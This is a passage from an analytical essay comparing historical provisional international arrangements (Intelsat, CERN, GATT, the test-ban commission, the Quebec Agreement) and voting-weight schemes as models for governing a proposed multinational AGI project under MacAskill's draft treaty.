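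A single member might have tried to delay the new treaty by refusing to join. Just before the first conference, English (1969) circulated a draft in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II* concluding that the treaty could take effect without every earlier member, as long as those left out received a fair financial settlement.

The interim treaty set 1 January 1970 as the target for permanent rules. The members met the deadlines for starting the process, but missed this target by more than three years because they could not agree. The interim rules stayed in force in the meantime, so the United States kept its majority throughout the talks.

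### What the definitive treaty changed

The definitive arrangements limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, so it could no longer make ordinary decisions alone. Each member's share now depended on its actual use of the satellites instead of an estimate based on telephone traffic. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat itself after a transition that ended in 1979.

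The treaty also created an assembly to discuss general policy, in which each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed two thirds of those voting. In DIPublico's copy of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), the assembly is the "principal organ", but many of its powers amount to expressing views and making recommendations, though it did decide on treaty amendments and on how to organise the executive. A Board of Governors handled daily management, and its members sat and voted according to their investment shares, which gave the largest users more weight.

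Regional satellite systems had been a major point of dispute. The interim arrangements banned them, and the United States wanted to keep the ban. The final text kept the aim of a single global system but included a procedure for members that wanted a separate one. The assembly would consider each plan and issue its findings as a recommendation. According to a State Department document, American officials intended to interpret this procedure strictly, so that supporters of a regional system would have to persuade two thirds of the assembly that it would not cause Intelsat significant economic harm.

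Washington could also discourage separate systems by refusing to launch their satellites, because Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. In a memorandum now in the US National Archives, one American official worried about launching an independent satellite for Canada. He wrote that if the Europeans thought it was wholly separate from Intelsat, there would be no way to refuse them the same help. In 1974 France and Germany launched a regional satellite, Symphonie, on an American rocket.

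Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It faced competition from regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Early control in exchange for later influence

In their position paper for the Rome talks, American officials judged that their bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system". They expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the final structure, perhaps in exchange for letting COMSAT manage the interim one. According to Forethought, the US negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, to benefit from their technological monopoly while they had it.

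All the parties expected the American lead to shrink, so both sides could gain from waiting to settle the permanent rules. The Europeans would negotiate them from a stronger position. The Americans cared most about early decisions, above all the choice of satellite, because that choice determined whether the system could serve developing countries. They got the geostationary system they wanted.

The exchange wasn't simple, since in 1967 the United States still proposed to keep COMSAT as manager and give the assembly little importance. The American technical lead had also shrunk less by 1971 than the bargain might suggest. European governments had not yet launched a communications satellite or built a launcher comparable to the American ones. Membership, however, had more than tripled. The United States wanted to keep those countries in a single system and had promised them a say in its rules.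 These facts probably explain its concessions better than European technical progress does.

### How far the comparison with AGI holds

Forethought lists four differences between communications satellites and AGI, and concludes that none of them makes Intelsat a bad model.

Forethought cites estimates of about $23 billion for today's satellite communications market and more than $600 billion for AI. It argues that larger benefits make agreement easier because even a small share would be worth a great deal to an ally. This is plausible for joining the project but less so for giving up control of it. The United States reduced its votes in Intelsat, whose founders expected to spend $200 million (about $2 billion today). A government that controlled AGI would give up much more by doing the same, and the other members would have more reason to fight over each percentage point.

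Military use nearly caused a serious dispute over the satellite system. In 1964 the Pentagon was negotiating for up to half the capacity of COMSAT's planned system. European governments called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to take part on those terms. Intelsat avoided the problem because armed forces could set up separate satellites, and its definitive treaty excluded military uses from the specialised services it could offer.

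A general-purpose AI system is much harder to divide in this way, because the same model could plan a delivery network or a military campaign. This seems the most serious of the four differences, since Intelsat succeeded partly by leaving the most sensitive uses to national governments. Forethought suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or giving a few founders full technical access and everyone else less. It also hopes that AI could help monitor how members use the models. Restricting membership would make secrets easier to protect, but would lose some of the broad membership that helped Intelsat's smaller members bargain.

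When Intelsat was founded, the US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the country's launchers. Governments had regulated telecommunications for at least half a century. In AI, by contrast, private companies lead development and own almost all the specialised chips. Forethought expects governments to become more involved, partly because of AI's military importance and energy needs, but is unsure whether this will happen soon enough.

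The 1962 act created a company before anyone had built a commercial satellite network, so Congress did not have to take one away from its owners. AT&T had plans, experimental satellites and political influence, but no operating global system. A joint AI project would have to buy, merge or displace companies that already have products, customers and research staff, and Intelsat offers little guidance on how to do that.

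The United States needed no foreign technology to build communications satellites, but for AI it depends on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, on ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential chipmaking machines, and on researchers from many countries. Forethought thinks this dependence could win allies better terms, though the talks might take longer because the parties would be more evenly matched.

US allies that supply the AI industry might lose their leverage. The United States could build up its own chip industry, or acquire enough chips to develop AGI before its allies used that leverage. European governments could accept weak interim terms for Intelsat in 1964 because they expected to be stronger at the next negotiation. These allies might instead be at their strongest before the first treaty, which would give them more reason to insist on a large say from the start.

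## What happened to other provisional international arrangements

Intelsat's members replaced their interim treaty three years later than planned, which is a fairly good result for a provisional arrangement. Others have unintentionally lasted for decades, and one ended when its strongest member passed a law that contradicted it. CERN's provisional Council, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the Preparatory Commission for the nuclear test ban were all explicitly temporary when they began. The UN Charter was meant to last, but its drafters promised a later chance to review it. The Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact between Britain and the United States on atomic weapons, left important post-war terms to be settled later.

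### CERN's provisional Council

A temporary council preceded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that proposals for a "CERN for AI" usually refer to. European governments opened an agreement to create the council for signature on 15 February 1952, and eleven states eventually signed. The *Agreement constituting a Council of Representatives of European States* (CVCE, 1952) required only five participating states and contributions worth $100,000, so it took effect after eleven weeks. Governments that had signed but not yet ratified could take full part in the council's work.

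Each member had one vote, whatever it contributed. West Germany promised $35,000 and Norway at most $5,000, while Denmark offered the help of the Institute of Theoretical Physics in Copenhagen instead of money. The agreement did not specify what majority decisions required and left the Council to write its own rules of procedure.

The Council's main job was to plan the laboratory, and it had to send governments a report containing a draft convention. The agreement would expire after 18 months, in early November 1953, or as soon as the convention took effect. Members could extend it only by signing a further agreement that also covered new funding, and the extension would not apply to states that did not join it. The treaty therefore specified who would write the permanent rules and what would happen if nobody agreed on them, while MacAskill's draft treaty for a joint AI project specifies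 neither.

The Council finished its draft in time. Delegates from 12 states considered its report in Paris on 1 July 1953 and approved the convention, according to the Dutch government's legal database, Overheid.nl. That left only four months for ratification before the Council was originally due to expire. A supplementary agreement had extended the Council on 30 June, according to the convention's preamble, reproduced in LawReader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*. The convention took effect on 29 September 1954, nearly 11 months after the original expiry date but within the extension.

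Britain did not sign the 1952 agreement. It attended the Paris conference and ratified the convention on 30 December 1953, as recorded in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960). Britain did not lose voting weight by staying out at first, because the convention also gave each state one vote. CERN normally decides by majority, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal note that draws heavily on conversations with language models.

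The voting rule stayed the same, so no member lost influence when the permanent rules replaced the interim ones. Members could not get the laboratory by keeping the interim Council, which existed mainly to plan it. The 1952 agreement describes this kind of research as a field "where the effort of any one country would be insufficient for the task".

All of this made the interim arrangements easier to replace than they would be in an AI project, because an AI project's interim board would already be building the valuable technology. CERN is a closer precedent for a provisional body that is allowed only to plan, recruit and draft. A joint AI project could begin with such a body but would lose much of the speed that makes interim terms attractive.

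### The GATT, provisional for 47 years

In 1947 governments met in Geneva to cut tariffs. They were also drafting a charter for an International Trade Organization. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was meant to protect the tariff cuts until the charter took effect and superseded most of the GATT's rules.

Several delegations warned that full approval of the GATT might take a long time. To avoid delaying the tariff cuts, eight governments, including the United States, Britain and France, signed a protocol on 30 October 1947 promising to apply the agreement "provisionally" from 1 January 1948. The protocol (in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*) had no end date, but any government could leave on 60 days' notice.

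The protocol also let governments apply Part II of the agreement, which covered matters such as discriminatory taxes on foreign goods, only as far as their existing legislation allowed. The drafters expected the charter to replace these rules soon and did not want governments to have to change their laws twice.

A 1949 dispute showed how the exemption worked in practice. A 1945 Brazilian law taxed some foreign products more heavily than similar Brazilian ones. A working party found that the taxes broke the GATT's rules but were allowed, because only Brazil's Congress could change them. Brazil could keep them for as long as it applied the agreement provisionally.

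Governments that joined later received the same exemption, usually for laws that existed on the date of their own accession protocol. Members discussing this in 1949 feared that using the 1947 date for everyone would discourage other governments from joining. Each accession could therefore add another government with old laws to protect and a reason to prefer the provisional terms.

The International Trade Organization never came into being. Governments signed its charter in Havana in March 1948, but the US Congress did not approve it, and in December 1950 the Truman administration stopped seeking approval. The GATT's drafters had allowed for delay. If the charter was not in force by the end of September 1949, members had to meet by the end of the year to decide whether to amend, supplement or maintain the GATT. Its provisional rules continued.

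GATT members revisited full application several times, including in 1955, 1965, 1977 and 1990. In 1955 they agreed unanimously that a government could accept the agreement fully and still keep the exemption for its old laws. But the agreement never entered into force definitively, so the exemption cannot be the only reason governments held back. They already had the tariff cuts, and formal acceptance offered them little more.

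The exemption caused disputes long after its purpose had gone. Norway relied on it to defend restrictions on imported apples and pears, but in 1989 a panel refused to extend the exemption beyond its original function "four decades after the entry into force of the Protocol".

The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the arrangement on 1 January 1995, and its agreement bound every member definitively. In December 1994, members of the old GATT had decided that the legal instruments under which they applied it would end one year after the WTO began, with a possible postponement of one more year. A government that stayed outside the WTO would therefore lose its old treaty rights too, so for the first time a reluctant government would be worse off if it did nothing.

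GATT's provisional rules were tolerable to its members for 47 years. Each member had one vote. According to Forethought's overview, decisions normally needed a majority, many amendments needed two thirds, and changes to the basic rules needed unanimity. No member held a majority that it would have lost under permanent rules, whereas MacAskill's draft would give the United States such a majority.

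### The test-ban commission

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It takes effect 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Because monitoring must be ready the day the treaty takes effect, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996. The Commission describes itself as an "interim organization" (CTBTO, *The Preparatory Commission*).

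CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) makes every state that signs the treaty a member of the Commission, with one representative. Members share the costs according to the UN's scale of contributions, and a state that has not paid a bill within a year normally loses its vote. The Commission tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and looks for a compromise. If that fails, procedural decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and substantive decisions need two thirds. The Commission continues until the end of the first conference of the treaty's parties. The resolution gives no date for that conference, which cannot happen until the treaty is in force.

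The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. It had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications in July 2026, according to Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them have no ratification in place. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

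The Commission can work while the treaty remains out of force largely because their thresholds are very different. The Commission needs the votes of at most 126 of its 188 members to approve its budget or settle any other matter of substance, so it can work without unanimity. But the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states on a fixed list ratify it, so any one of them can block it. Since 1999 the ratifying states have held a conference every second year on how to speed up ratification, but a conference cannot remove a state from the list.

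Much of what the treaty provides for exists anyway. Robert Floyd, the Commission's head, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in late 2026 that its planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories was more than 90% ready. Russia hosts 32 of these facilities. It finished the last one in December 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification, and still sends their data to Vienna, where all signatories can use it.

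The exception is on-site inspection, which the treaty allows only once it is in force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia in late 2026, playing the inspectors and the inspected state. Until the treaty is in force, a signatory that has not ratified it, such as the United States or China, receives the monitoring data without having to admit inspectors. The monitoring probably reduces the pressure on these governments to ratify.

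Floyd counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. This restraint is not due to the Commission alone, because several nuclear powers also announced their own moratoriums. It may not last, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

The most useful lesson for a joint AI project concerns the ratification rule. Founders might require unanimous approval of the definitive arrangement to protect weaker members from terms they dislike. But if the interim rules stayed in force until ratification, that requirement would also let the strongest member keep them indefinitely by declining to ratify.

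### The UN Charter's review conference

The UN Charter of 1945 was not an interim treaty, but Article 109 offered the prospect of a later conference to review it. This was a concession to the many smaller states that had objected, at the San Francisco conference that produced the Charter, to the five permanent members' veto in the Security Council. If no review conference had been held before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the question of calling one would automatically go on that session's agenda.

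Article 109 also made the conference easier to call in 1955, when a simple majority of the General Assembly would be enough instead of the usual two thirds. The conference would also need the votes of any seven of the Security Council's eleven members, so no permanent member could veto it. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, written for the American delegation, predicted outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc, but reported reservations among Commonwealth, west European, Scandinavian and neutral governments.

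According to the United Nations, the General Assembly had ordered a legal study in 1953 of how UN bodies had applied each article of the Charter, mainly to help members make this decision.

Washington wanted the review mainly to end the veto over the admission of new members, a change Moscow would not accept. Propaganda was also a motive. The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, thought that the two or three years before a conference met would offer "tremendous psychological possibilities to expose the Soviet position", according to minutes in a State Department collection. Another delegate pointed out that few delegations besides the American one were enthusiastic.

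The British offered a way to agree on a review conference without setting a date. Their informal draft resolution, contained in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, declared a conference desirable "at an appropriate time" and proposed a committee of 11 states to advise on when to hold it. The Assembly adopted a similar resolution in November 1955, but with a committee of all the members. The committee never settled on a date, and no review conference has met in the 71 years since.

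As written, the clause put the question to a vote on time and under an easier rule than usual. But members could vote yes without setting a date, and the existing Charter remained in force. Even if a conference had agreed on changes, any permanent member of the Security Council could still have blocked them, because they needed ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members.

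Other changes also relieved some of the pressure for a review. In December 1955 the great powers agreed to admit 16 new members at once, which dealt with much of the American complaint. An ordinary amendment enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15 in 1965. The permanent members could accept both changes without giving up their vetoes.

In a joint AI project, a duty to "consider" permanent rules could fail in the same way. The draft treaty requires more than that, but it names no one to convene the talks, so members could still put them off until "an appropriate time".

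### The Quebec Agreement

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943 to combine American and British work on the atomic bomb, called "Tube Alloys" in the text. This is the only case here in which governments jointly developed a decisive military technology.

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, committed Britain and the United States never to use atomic weapons against each other. Each needed the other's consent to use them against anyone else or to share information about them with others. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would agree the programme of work, keep it under review and allocate scarce materials. The agreement set no voting rule for the committee, which remained under the governments' control.

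The partners were already unequal. The agreement stated that "a far greater expense has fallen upon the United States", and it let the American president specify the terms on which Britain would share in any post-war industrial and commercial benefits. Scientists working on the same research would exchange information fully, but exchanges about large production plants depended on special arrangements that the committee had to approve. The agreement had no end date or renegotiation clause.

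The consent rule did operate once on the most important decision, the use of the bomb against Japan. The committee recorded Britain's agreement in July 1945, and a US State Department note to the committee's records confirms that the Quebec Agreement required it. Since Britain agreed readily, the episode does not show whether a British refusal would have stopped the Americans.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also initialled a note promising that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. Both promises were secret, and few members of Congress knew of them when, in August 1946, they passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most sharing of atomic information with other countries. Britain decided to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952.

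Secrecy made the breach easier, but the change in American needs probably mattered more. In 1943 British scientists and ideas could still speed up the work. By 1946 the Americans had the plants, the designs and finished weapons. They still needed uranium, much of it from the Belgian Congo, over which Britain had some influence. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent in a deal that secured more of the ore for the United States and restored a limited exchange of information. Britain's remaining leverage came from a material that the Americans could not yet get elsewhere, and allies with chipmaking equipment might bargain over AI in the same way.

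### Replacement, drift and collapse compared

The table compares the clauses and interests that might explain these results.

| Arrangement | Fixed deadline | Default if talks fail | Who gained from delay | Did the leading state still need its partners? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's provisional Council | Yes, 18 months, with possible extension | The agreement lapses | No obvious beneficiary | Yes, to share the cost and expertise | Replaced after 29 months |
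| GATT | None for permanent rules, only for a meeting in 1949 | Provisional rules continue | Governments with old protective laws | Yes, for access to their markets | Replaced after 47 years |
| Test-ban Preparatory Commission | None | The Commission continues and the treaty stays out of force | States that want to avoid inspections or keep the option to test | Partly, for monitoring stations on their territory | Still preparatory after 30 years |
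| UN Charter review | A vote in 1955, but no date for the conference | The Charter continues | The five permanent members | Yes, but its veto protected its position | No conference |
| Quebec Agreement | None | No rule | The United States | Much less after 1945, except for uranium | Sharing mostly ended after three years |

These cases are weak evidence about cause and effect. They are famous and were not selected at random, so they cannot show how often provisional arrangements succeed. CERN had a deadline, an automatic lapse, equal votes, modest costs and a shared need for partners, so its history cannot show which of these mattered. The other two cases are imperfect comparisons, because the Charter was never provisional and the Quebec Agreement was a wartime pact between two leaders.

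Intelsat's members replaced its interim rules even though those rules would have continued if the talks had failed. An automatic lapse is therefore not necessary for replacement, although it may help. At both Intelsat and CERN, a named body had a deadline. CERN's Council had to submit a draft convention before its term ran out, and Intelsat's committee had to submit its report by a set date. By contrast, GATT members in 1949 and the General Assembly in 1955 only had to decide whether to change anything.

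The thresholds for adopting permanent rules also differed. Two thirds of Intelsat's members could bring its definitive treaty into force, whereas the test-ban treaty must be ratified by all 44 states it names. The Commission could not have solved that problem through good drafting, because the signatories had finished the text before it existed.

Drift and collapse seem to have different causes. The GATT and the test-ban Commission drifted because most participants already had much of what they wanted, and those who preferred delay could not be outvoted. Both arrangements survived because members still gained from working together. The Quebec Agreement collapsed once the United States could do without most of what Britain offered. An expiry date would not have saved it, because the United States would have welcomed the expiry.

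This explanation fits the cases, but it comes from looking at their outcomes first, and other explanations might fit as well. Domestic politics and personal trust between leaders also changed during these years, and the Cold War began.

MacAskill's draft has a deadline, as CERN's Council did, but its interim terms would probably continue by default, as the GATT's did. By the time of the talks, the smaller founders might have as little leverage as Britain had in 1946. The draft treaty doesn't give any individual founder even the right of consent that Britain had on paper.

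## Votes by state, by population or by contribution

A founding member without a right of consent can protect itself only through its votes, so how the treaty allocates them matters a great deal. The treaty can give every state the same number of votes, or allocate votes in proportion to population or according to what each member pays or has at stake. Several organisations combine these methods.

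### The principle behind each basis

Giving each state an equal vote reflects sovereign equality, the principle that every state has the same legal standing whatever its size. The earliest international organisations required unanimity, because governments believed that outvoting a state violated its sovereignty. According to Forethought, technical unions began to use majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Unanimity was impractical for them, their powers were narrow, and their delegates were often experts, who accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did. Most UN agencies now give each state one vote and decide by majority.

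Allocating votes by population rests on the idea that each person should count the same wherever she lives, so a state with ten times the people should have ten times the votes. Democracies apply this principle at home, but none of the international organisations that Forethought surveyed allocates votes by population alone.

Voting by contribution gives the most say to the members that pay the most towards an organisation or have the most to lose from its decisions. Commodity organisations began to vote this way after the First World War, because they had narrow functions and could easily measure each member's imports or exports. Development banks weight votes by members' financial contributions, and Intelsat weighted them by members' use of its satellites. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring dispute in which rich states demand more power because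 they contribute more money.

A country can have a large stake in a joint AI project without paying for it. Kenya, for example, might contribute nothing to a project that could still transform its economy and threaten its security. Allocating votes by stake in this sense would be closer to allocating them by population than by payment.

Powerful states have accepted equal votes mainly where losing a vote does them little harm. UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and Forethought says powerful states insisted on this because they expected to be outvoted. Western governments accepted equal votes in the GATT because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. The board of an AI project would make binding decisions about a valuable technology, and MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Equal votes would therefore be much harder for the US government to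 accept, even though they work at CERN.

### Votes per person

One vote per state gives people in small countries a much larger share of a vote than people in large ones. In 2023, the United States had about 343 million inhabitants and Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, had about 10,000, so a Tuvaluan would have about 34,000 times as much of a vote as an American.

Forethought rejects equal votes partly because, it claims, each of around 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. A country meets that condition if it has fewer than about 3.43 million people, a threshold just above Mongolia's population and just below Eritrea's. About 64 of the UN's 193 members are that small.

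The claim is right only if the count includes dependent territories. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) covers 237 countries and areas, including Puerto Rico, Greenland and Macao, and about 105 of them are below the line. But territories would not normally have votes in an organisation of states, so the relevant number is the 64 states below the line. This hardly weakens the argument, because those states have a third of the votes in the General Assembly but only about 73 million people, less than 1% of the world's population.

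The disparity would be smaller in MacAskill's proposed project, because the smallest of its nine founding members is New Zealand, with 5.2 million people. If each member had an equal vote, a New Zealander would have about 65 times as much voting weight as an American. The table compares each founder's share of votes under three rules, using 2023 population figures.

| Founding member | Population (millions) | One vote per state | By population | By square root of population |
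|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 343.5 | 11.1% | 45.1% | 25.6% |
| Japan | 124.4 | 11.1% | 16.3% | 15.4% |
| Germany | 84.5 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| Britain | 68.7 | 11.1% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| South Korea | 51.7 | 11.1% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Canada | 39.3 | 11.1% | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| Australia | 26.5 | 11.1% | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| Netherlands | 18.1 | 11.1% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| New Zealand | 5.2 | 11.1% | 0.7% | 3.2% |

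None of these rules gives the United States the 52% of votes it has in MacAskill's draft. Votes by contribution could give it more, because the American economy produces roughly 60% of the nine countries' combined output. If members paid in proportion to national income and received votes in proportion to their payments, the United States would have about 60% of the votes.

### The square-root law

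In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose showed that, under certain assumptions, votes in proportion to population give citizens of large countries more influence than citizens of small ones. In his two-stage model, citizens vote in their own country, and a delegate then casts the country's votes on an international council for the side that won at home. A citizen decides the final outcome only if her vote changes the national result and her country's votes change the council's decision. Her influence is therefore the product of these two probabilities.

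1. She changes the national result only if all the other voters split evenly. In a country with three voters, the other two can vote in four equally likely ways and split evenly in two of them, so the probability is 1/2. With five voters, the other four split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, so it is 3/8.
2. For a large number of voters, N, the probability is close to √(2/πN), or about 0.8 divided by the square root of N. It is about 8% with 101 voters and 0.8% with 10,001. A hundred times as many voters make her ten times less likely to be decisive, not a hundred times.
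3. To give citizens of every country the same influence, the council's rules must make up for this difference. A country's chance of deciding the council's vote must therefore grow in proportion to the square root of its population.

If everyone votes, a citizen's chance of deciding the national result is about 1 in 23,000 in a country of 340 million people and 1 in 2,900 in a country of 5.2 million. The larger country has 65 times as many people, but it needs only about 8 times the power on the council, the square root of 65, for citizens of both to have equal influence. Equal power for the two countries would give a citizen of the smaller one about 8 times the influence of a citizen of the larger, while power proportional to population would give the citizen of the larger country about 8 times as much.

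The law concerns a country's chance of deciding the outcome, which can differ greatly from its share of the votes. The last column of the table therefore only roughly approximates what the law requires.

The law also assumes that voters choose independently and are equally likely to vote either way, but real voters respond to the same parties, news and events. If instead every level of national support from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the chance that the other voters in a country of N voters split evenly is exactly 1/N. That chance is inversely proportional to population, so equal influence would require votes in proportion to population. The case for giving large countries much less than their population share therefore depends on how independently people vote.

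In Penrose's model, delegates also vote with the majority at home on every question, whereas governments settle most foreign policy without a referendum. Poland nevertheless proposed in 2007 that votes in the European Union be weighted by the square root of each member's population, but the other members did not adopt the proposal.

### How existing organisations combine the bases

The Treaty of Nice gave each state a negotiated number of votes in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws. Germany had 29 votes and Poland had 27, although Germany had more than twice as many people. Forethought cites these weights as an example of a rule that came from bargaining instead of objective criteria.

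The Treaty of Lisbon replaced weighted votes in the Council of the EU with a double majority. A proposal needs the support of 55% of the member states, and those states must have 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal does not come from the European Commission, the 55% threshold rises to 72%. The change took effect in 2014, with a transition until 2017. Decisions on security and tax still require unanimity.

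If only the population count applied, Germany, France and Italy could together block any proposal, because they have about 47% of the EU's people. The treaty prevents this by requiring at least four opposing states to block a proposal on population alone. Only the count by states is unweighted, although Forethought classes the Council as unweighted.

For MacAskill's nine founders, the same rule would require five states with 65% of the combined population. The eight founders other than the United States have only 55%, so the United States could block any proposal alone. If the project also copied the requirement that at least four states oppose a proposal to block it, the United States would need three allies. Negotiators might treat this clause as a detail, but it would determine whether the United States had a veto. Without the clause, India and China could also block a proposal together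 if membership were worldwide, since they would have 35.4% of the population, just above the threshold.

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the deep ocean floor, separates different kinds of stake. Forethought describes a council of 36 states in four chambers:

- four of the largest consumers of the minerals found in the seabed
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining
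- four exporters of the same minerals, at least two of them developing countries
- 24 developing states, including six with special interests, such as large or landlocked countries

Each state has one vote. A substantive decision needs the support of two thirds of the whole council and at least half the votes in every chamber. Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. Decisions on distributing benefits must be unanimous.

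Voting in separate chambers avoids having to weigh population against financial contribution, because each chamber can object before the chambers' votes are combined. A joint AI project could have one chamber for the states that host its data centres, another for those that supply its chips and a third for all other states. Each additional chamber would be another group that could cause deadlock.

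The voting rules were probably not the only reason the United States stayed out of the Authority. Forethought says that the United States refused to join without weighted voting, but the Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement that introduced the chambers, and the Senate never approved it.

ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, weights votes by contribution. The European Union has about 45%, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have about 9% each. India has the same vote as South Korea despite having almost 28 times as many people. In a simple majority vote, the European Union would need only one partner, and the other six could outvote it only if they all agreed. But many of the most important decisions require unanimity, so the weights do not apply to the budget, changes to cost sharing, new members, amendments or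 the choice of director-general.

Some bodies that weight votes by money also allocate some votes to promote equality. At the World Bank's main lending arm, about 5% of the votes are basic votes that do not depend on capital. The Bank's investment insurance agency adds votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. O'Neill and Peleg call a compromise used by a Jewish community in seventeenth-century Moravia the natural analogue of a two-house system for international organisations.

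### What studies of voting rules have found

The political scientists Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton compiled the voting rules of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought's summary of their 2015 article, about 45% of post-war organisations used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Smaller and security-related organisations were more likely to use unanimity. How democratic the founding states were made no significant difference.

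Going by these patterns, a joint AI project would most likely require unanimity, because it would be small and closely tied to security. Weighted voting is most common in development banks and commodity organisations. The study covers which rules governments chose but not how well those rules worked. It also classifies each organisation under a single voting rule, although many use different rules for different decisions.

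Members may not use the formal voting rule in practice. Almost all international organisations have official voting rules, but many often decide by consensus (Payton 2010). The formal rule still matters, because members negotiate knowing what would happen if they voted.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations that states created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where members decide by weighted or majority voting than where they decide unanimously. They argue that weak states want the right to leave as insurance against policies they cannot block. MacAskill's draft has weighted votes but no exit clause, so its smaller members would lack a protection that similar organisations often provide.

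*Voting Rules in International Organizations*, by the law professors Posner and Sykes, explains voting rules as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to win enough support. Exploitation costs are the losses that a majority can impose on the states it outvotes. A higher voting threshold raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs.

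According to Forethought's summary of the theory, similar states should choose lower voting thresholds because they have less to fear from one another. So should patient states, which tend to be rich. By this reasoning, nine rich democracies would not need a high threshold, but the reasoning assumes ordinary stakes. If the project could become a world government, losing one vote might be catastrophic and irreversible, which would justify a much higher threshold for some decisions.

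Posner and Sykes consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory. They blame this more on the difficulty of designing a system that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests than on great powers or weak international law. They argue that quadratic voting could, in theory, solve the problem. According to *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015), quadratic voting is meant to correct a flaw in majority rule with equal votes, which gives no extra weight to people who care more about the result. A mildly interested majority can therefore override a minority with much more to lose.

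Under quadratic voting, members buy votes, and the total price is the square of the number bought. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) gives an example in which one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. Successive votes therefore cost $1, $3, $5, $7, $9 and so on. Someone who values a vote at $8 buys four, because the fifth would cost $9. Someone who values a vote at $4 buys two, so the person who cares twice as much gets twice the votes. At a flat price of $5 per vote, the first person would buy as many votes as she could afford and the second would buy none.

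This would be hard to apply to governments. The amount a state will pay depends on its wealth as well as on how much it cares, so the United States could outbid New Zealand on a question that mattered more to New Zealand. Allies could also pay less by splitting their purchases. Ten votes cost a single buyer $100, but two partners who buy five each pay $50 in total. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too new or unusual for anyone to implement soon.

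According to Forethought, Diana Panke and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 1,000 delegates from about 50 international organisations, who rated how well their own organisation functioned on a fixed scale. Regional organisations received higher ratings than global ones for legitimacy and problem-solving. Ratings on both measures were also higher where delegates deliberated with one another, while problem-solving ratings were lower where decisions required consensus.

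These results give some support to a small group that does not require unanimity. But delegates may have reasons to rate their own organisation well or badly, and they do not speak for countries outside it. A group of democracies on four continents may also find cooperation harder than the members of a regional organisation, who are neighbours with long-standing ties.

Some allies have already accepted unequal votes. Britain and the Netherlands, for example, joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3% and 1% of the votes. Forethought tentatively concludes that weighted voting would be feasible among Western allies, since most opposition to it has come from developing countries. It acknowledges that governments may accept unequal votes only in lending institutions, or only where members make substantial financial contributions.

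### A coalition of democracies or a global vote

In a worldwide project, the United States would have 4.2% of the votes if they were allocated by population, and 0.5% if each UN member had one vote. Forethought therefore thinks a global democratic project is unlikely to be feasible. It also argues that a global vote would leave out most beings with moral status, because most of them will live in the future, and animals and digital minds would have no vote either.

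The eight countries Forethought considers likely members are the founders in the table, except New Zealand. Forethought notes that the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, classifies all eight as liberal or electoral democracies. Forethought argues that a global vote might increase the risk of authoritarianism, and compares the 31% support for authoritarian rule in these countries with 64% overall.

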